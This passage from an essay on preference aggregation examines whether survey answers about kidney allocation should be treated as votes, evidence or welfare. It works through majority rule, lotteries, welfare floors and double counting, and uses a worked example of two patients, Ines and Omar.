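Another possibility is to treat the answers as votes on policy. The thirty townspeople who favour X would then have a say in the law school's admission rules, but their pleasure at X's success would not be a benefit that the school has to maximise. This approach doesn't depend on voters gaining anything from the result, but it does depend on who is entitled to vote and which questions a vote may settle. Paid volunteers on a website have no authority to set transplant policy, and even a legitimate electorate might lack the right to put people of one race last.

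The answers could also be evidence about which allocation is right. Freedman and colleagues link their method to research that treats voting as a way of estimating "an underlying truth". If so, extra answers increase our confidence that an allocation is right without making it more valuable, as with the raters who reported that a reply would humiliate Chloe. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents favour one patient, and each respondent independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the two patients were equally likely beforehand to have the better claim, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5 to the power of 40, or about 11 million to one. But if all 100 were repeating the same two or three opinions they had heard elsewhere, their answers would provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones.

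People's answers are also unreliable because they sometimes change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answers about uncontroversial pairs but gave different answers about controversial ones 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Changes were more common when people found the choice difficult. A planner who treats the answers as evidence can average out these random changes, but not a prejudice that most respondents share.

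The surveys alone are not enough to show which treatment is right. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing the rules. That makes the answers sound like votes or advice. But when the researchers asked people how they had decided, many mixed up their own way of choosing with the policy they would recommend.

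### Two patients with the same to gain

Suppose Ines is 30 and Omar is 60, and a kidney would give either of them ten more years of life. Of 100 respondents who know this, 70 think Ines should get it and 30 think Omar should. An algorithm will face many choices exactly like this one.

Majority rule always gives the kidney to Ines. A proportional lottery, which lets a randomly chosen respondent decide each time, gives it to her 70 per cent of the time. If the planner weighs the patients' own interests equally, neither has a stronger claim, so a fair coin gives it to each of them half the time.

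Majority rule looks best for the people who answered the survey. Suppose each respondent gains 1 unit when the algorithm picks their favoured patient. Compared with the coin toss, majority rule gives each of the 70 a gain of 0.5 and each of the 30 a loss of 0.5, for a total of 20. Under the lottery, the gains and losses are 0.2 each, for a total of 8. This measure gives no value to equal consideration for Ines and Omar.

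### The impact space

Real algorithms make many decisions, and respondents who lose on one may win on another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for working out who gains and loses overall. It describes each option by its features, such as the years of life a patient would gain, and assumes that a respondent's utility is a weighted sum of those features.

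If θ_n is the list of respondent n's weights, α is the difference in features between two options, and p is the model's probability of picking the first, the respondent's welfare is

U_n = average of [θ_n · α × (p − ½)] = θ_n · ψ, where ψ = average of [α × (p − ½)].

The average is over all the choices the model will face, and the ½ makes ψ zero for a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's impact. It measures how much more of each feature, such as years of life, the model's choices deliver than random choices would. The set of all possible impacts is the impact space.

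A model's probabilities depend on its internal settings in a complicated way, but each respondent's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries in ψ. The impact space is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible impacts is possible too. Finding the model with the highest total welfare is therefore a standard linear optimisation problem. The problem remains standard if engineers add a floor, which limits how much any respondent may lose. The solution is then the same as if they had given extra weight to the respondents who would otherwise fall below the floor. They can set a floor for a group in the same way, using the weighted sum of its members' preferences.

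In the case of Ines and Omar, a floor of −0.1 limits Ines's chance to 60 per cent, since each of Omar's 30 supporters then loses 0.1:

| Rule | Ines's chance | Omar's chance | Respondents' total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Proportional lottery | 70% | 30% | 8 |
| Highest total with a floor of −0.1 | 60% | 40% | 4 |
| Highest total with a floor of 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
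| Equal consideration | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A floor of zero leads to the same coin toss as equal consideration, but it does so by protecting the 30 people who would be displeased if Omar lost, not Omar himself. If all 100 respondents had favoured Ines, nobody in the calculation would lose anything from choosing her, and Omar would never get a kidney under any floor.

The utilities are those of the survey respondents, not of the patients who receive kidneys. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit each person's weights to that person's own choices, and the choices in the kidney data come from people who took part in surveys like Boerstler and colleagues'. "Harm" here means that the algorithm picks patients the respondent would not have picked. The word is closer to its ordinary meaning when people rate chatbot replies, since they may use chatbots themselves.

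The method also treats consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling, although, as with Daniel and Chloe, choices alone cannot show who cares more. If one respondent picks the younger of two otherwise identical patients 90 per cent of the time, the fitted difference in utility is ln(9), or 2.2 units. If another picks the older patient 60 per cent of the time, the difference is ln(1.5), or 0.4 units, in the older patient's favour. When everyone's utilities are added up, the first respondent outweighs five people like the second.

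Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on four sets of choices. For each, they worked out how much of the highest possible total welfare a lottery among the respondents would lose:

| Choices about | Who answered | Welfare lost by the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | Survey respondents, with about 400 choices each | 15.7% |
| Replies from language models | 2,387 people in an international survey | 26.0% |
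| Where to send donated food | 19 people involved in a food-rescue programme | 31.0% |
| Driverless-car crashes | Moral Machine visitors with 100 to 500 choices each | 41.8% |

The lottery loses least when respondents largely agree. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour but disagreed about how much. In the Moral Machine and chatbot data, they often disagreed about both. The lottery also prevents people from gaining by exaggerating, because only the direction of each person's choice matters.

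Ordinary chatbot training is close to this lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, pooling everyone's ratings has the same effect as letting a randomly chosen rater answer each question. A model trained on the 100 answers would therefore pick Ines 70 per cent of the time. If its operators made it always give its most likely answer, it would follow majority rule.

On the chatbot data, some respondents were worse off than they would have been with random replies, whether the model maximised total welfare, was built from pooled ratings or followed the lottery. A floor on individual welfare removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare. Most of that drop came from a few people whose preferences differed greatly from everyone else's.

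A model that treats utility as a weighted sum of features can still represent non-linear preferences, because the features can include squares and other combinations. Ten of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that adding squared terms raised the share of choices predicted correctly in the kidney data from 87.8 to 89.1 per cent. Using the simpler model reduced respondents' welfare by only about 1 per cent.

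### Where double counting enters

None of the rules so far counts anything twice, because each uses either the respondents' answers or the patients' benefits. Double counting arises when a planner adds the two together.

Suppose a kidney would give Ines and Omar ten years each, counted as 10 points. If each respondent's preference adds 0.1, the 70 who favor Ines raise her total to 17, and the 30 who favor Omar raise his to 13. Omar would lose even if the kidney gave him 13 years, since his total would be only 16. The gap grows with the size of the survey. With 1,000 respondents split the same way, Ines would have 80 and Omar 40, and he would lose even if he gained 49 years. The law school case has the same structure, with townspeople in place of survey respondents.

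Double counting can also come from respondents' reasons. Eight of the 20 interviewees used age as a proxy for life expectancy. Suppose another pair of patients would gain 20 years and 12 years, and the planner already counts those years. If respondents favour the younger patient because they expect younger people to live longer, a bonus for youth counts part of the eight-year difference again. Freedman and colleagues' survey makes this more likely because it gave the patients' ages but not the years they would gain. Boerstler and colleagues told respondents how many years each patient would gain and left out age.

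The same issue arises with dependents. One interviewee would place a "little bit higher value on the life that is supporting other lives". If the planner already counts what a patient's children would lose, giving the patient extra weight for having children counts that loss twice.

Some reasons for favouring the young have nothing to do with how much a patient would gain. A respondent may think that, in fairness, Ines has the stronger claim because Omar has already had 30 more years of life. A planner who found this view convincing could, like Dworkin's official, adopt it as a rule without counting how many people hold it.

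### Limits on the criteria

Some criteria that respondents favour conflict with professional rules. The American Medical Association's code of ethics says that policies for allocating scarce treatment should rest on medical need and likely benefit, and it rules out considering social worth or a patient's contribution to their own illness. That excludes using criminal records or punishing a patient for past drinking. Doctors may still consider whether drinking would make a transplant less likely to succeed.

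Some interviewees used a patient's past behaviour to predict whether the patient would look after the kidney, while others thought that people who had ignored warnings deserved lower priority. A score fitted to their choices mixes the two reasons, so a hospital could not tell how much of the weight on drinking it was allowed to use.

Age is less clear-cut, since American kidney policy already takes it into account to some extent. For driverless cars, Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids the software to weigh people's lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering somebody. A German carmaker therefore could not use the preference for the young found by the Moral Machine, even if every visitor had shared it.

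Freedman and colleagues filtered patient attributes by asking people which ones were acceptable to consider. This kept out race, but would do so only as long as most people reject it. More people supported using criminal record than opposed it, and it missed the final list only because few people mentioned it.

### Do respondents want their answers used?

There is little direct evidence on whether respondents would endorse this use of their answers. Thirteen of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviewees thought that AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. The interviewers asked whether AI could help medical professionals, but not whether the interviewees' own choices should set its weights. Someone who supports an AI that applies doctors' criteria might object to one that copies the public's.

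Four interviewees changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining their reasons, so an algorithm trained on their first answers would have learned views they no longer held. Others distrusted their own preferences. Some wanted an AI to be more objective than they were, for example because they suspected that being parents made them favour patients with children. An algorithm trained on their choices would copy any such bias.
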